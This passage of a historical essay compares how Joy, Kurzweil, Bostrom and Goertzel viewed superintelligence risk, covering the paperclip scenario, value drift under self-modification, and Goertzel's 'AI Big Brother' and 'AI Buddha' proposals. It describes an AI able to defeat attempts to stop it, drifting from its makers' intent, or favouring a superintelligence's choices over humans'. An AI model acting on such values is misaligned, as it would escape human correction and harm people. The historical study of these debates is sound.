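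Joy doubted that people who moved into machines would still be themselves, or even human. Goertzel (2004), by contrast, complained in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* that Kurzweil made the future sound too much like the present world "but with funkier technology around".

### Bostrom: with great care, as soon as possible

Bostrom's 1998 paper is mostly a forecast. He estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He gave the danger one paragraph near the end. He called it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that a superintelligence would be harmless. He predicted that people would probably build one without a guarantee, for the sake of profit, curiosity or ideology, or because some of them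 did not mind if machines gradually replaced humanity.

Bostrom was describing what people would do, not recommending it. He was already arguing with Yudkowsky on the extropians' list that people should protect themselves through the machine's values, so he did not learn about the problem from *Creating Friendly AI*. Over the next five years, he devoted more of his published work to it.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom listed possible causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people may be living in. His example of badly programmed superintelligence was much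 the same as the Riemann hypothesis disaster in *Creating Friendly AI*. He thanked Brian Atkins for comments and Joy for discussions, so he was in touch with both sides of the argument over relinquishment.

A superintelligence could also ruin the future without killing everyone. If a small group controlled the first one, for instance, they could permanently impose their own peculiar values on the world. The builders therefore had to be fair as well as competent.

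Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers had to give the first superintelligence philanthropic values from the start, because it might be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. He wanted at least all human beings, and probably many other sentient creatures, to get a significant share of the benefits. A bad mistake by the designers might produce a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, and which turned first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It might also produce a world that looked desirable but had irreversibly lost something people need to flourish.

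He thought a machine with a friendly goal would not choose to become unfriendly. He wrote that a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. This doesn't apply reliably to humans because they have too many competing drives, so he recommended building a superintelligence with one clearly identified top goal.

The designers could leave the details of that goal to the superintelligence by asking it to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to act on that estimate, so Bostrom insisted on getting the first motivation right. The next year Yudkowsky put a similar idea of idealised judgment at the centre of coherent extrapolated volition.

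He still wanted superintelligence soon. He argued that if it is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people cannot avoid its risk forever. A superintelligence could greatly reduce the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80%.

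Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". The two aims can conflict, because care takes time. With these invented numbers, hurrying stops being worthwhile once it raises the risk from superintelligence above 44%. Yudkowsky's case for haste has the same weakness.

Bostrom was more willing than Yudkowsky to hold dangerous technologies back. In 2002 he recommended "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down harmful ones. He agreed that a complete ban on a profitable technology was probably impossible. But he thought that if a country refused to control nanomachines that could destroy the biosphere, other countries might have to compel it, even by attacking first. He did not propose this for superintelligence, although he listed it as the same kind of threat.

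### Goertzel: can Friendliness survive?

Bostrom's argument about the friend covers only deliberate changes. Goertzel was more worried about accidental ones. He was building an AI system called Novamente, and in *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), a message to a mailing list that March, he described how an AI could lose its Friendliness while trying to keep it:

1. The AI modifies itself to become more Friendly.
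2. It makes a small error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly.
3. It relies on this poorer judgement when it next modifies itself.
4. More errors follow, and its idea of Friendliness moves further from what its makers meant.

He thought an order never to change the idea would not help much, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from other concepts. For example, an AI might keep the rule "do not harm people" word for word while its understanding of "harm" changed.

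Yudkowsky's design contains a partial answer, since an AI that regards its description of Friendliness as fallible has a reason to let people correct it. This works as long as the drift does not affect how the AI interprets their corrections. Goertzel also relied on people, suggesting that an AI in constant contact with Friendly humans would be more likely to keep a human idea of Friendliness, much as people who talk to one another tend to use words in the same way. This seems least likely to work for an AI that has become far more intelligent than the humans around it.

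In an essay that May, Goertzel (2002) argued that Yudkowsky had also put the wrong goal at the top. He believed that minds naturally place abstract ideas above concrete ones, and that a self-modifying AI would sooner or later arrange its values the same way. He considered being good to humans a fairly concrete value, and one that doesn't come naturally to a machine, so he thought an AI that started with it at the top would almost certainly overturn its whole system of values later.

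He proposed building in more abstract values, such as creating new patterns, keeping a diversity of patterns and preserving old ones that had proved useful. Programmers could define these mathematically. Life and happiness were harder to build in, because a young AI has no concept of either. Its teachers would have to repeatedly give it a kind of pleasure when it was with living things or happy people. It could then learn to be good to humans as one consequence of these broader values.

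Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky had much evidence. Goertzel admitted that nobody had a theory for estimating whether a goal would survive, and that he intuitively thought failure very likely while Yudkowsky thought it unlikely. In his first response, *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_* (2002), Yudkowsky picked out the claim about abstract values as new to their discussions.

Goertzel's proposal may make an AI's values more stable, but only by making them less useful to people. He expected the abstract values to survive better than the taught ones. If only the abstract values survive, the AI will eventually care only about new and varied patterns. Human beings provide some of these, but a superintelligence could probably make more interesting ones from the same atoms. A less stable goal that included people might be a better choice.

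By 2004 Goertzel saw two main options. "AI Big Brother" was a stable AI dictator that would keep people peaceful and prosperous and prevent them from creating dangerous technology. This is relinquishment enforced by a machine, which would answer Yudkowsky's objection that "we" cannot enforce it ourselves, though Joy would surely have rejected such a dictator. "AI Buddha" would improve itself freely, following a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth. It would try to increase happiness, growth and choice, where growth meant more numerous and more complex patterns in the universe.

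He included growth because an AI that cared only about happiness might fill the universe with unchanging bliss. He included choice because humans are far less happy than a mind could be, and without that value they were "basically begging to be transcended". But choice was only one value among several, so if two beings wanted incompatible things, he sided with the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth overall. Between a human and a superintelligence, that would often be the superintelligence.

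Goertzel tentatively preferred AI Buddha, but wanted much more research with primitive AIs before anyone decided. Like Yudkowsky in 1998, he could imagine a future that was good without being good for humans. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) still thought that friendliness probably couldn't be guaranteed, but that people could improve the odds.

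### The four compared

| Author | Outcome expected | Condition required | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Possible extinction, with some hope of avoiding it | Give up the most dangerous research | Governments, companies and scientists everywhere |
| Kurzweil | People merge with their machines and flourish | Keep humane values alive as technology advances | Society as a whole |
| Bostrom | Enormous benefits or extinction | A friendly top goal from the start | The designers of the first superintelligence |
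| Goertzel | A better universe, with serious risks for humans | Values that survive self-modification | The AI's builders and teachers |

Only Bostrom adopted a condition close to Yudkowsky's. Goertzel accepted that builders had to give an AI good values, but not that Friendliness to humans should come first. Joy and Kurzweil both looked mainly to society, rather than to the AI's designers, for an answer to the danger, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether to go ahead.

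Kurzweil's forecast has hardly changed. In 2025 he expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. That year Goertzel rejected the prediction by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone, and continued to favour open, decentralised development. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argued that people now alive may have good reason to accept a high risk to get it soon.
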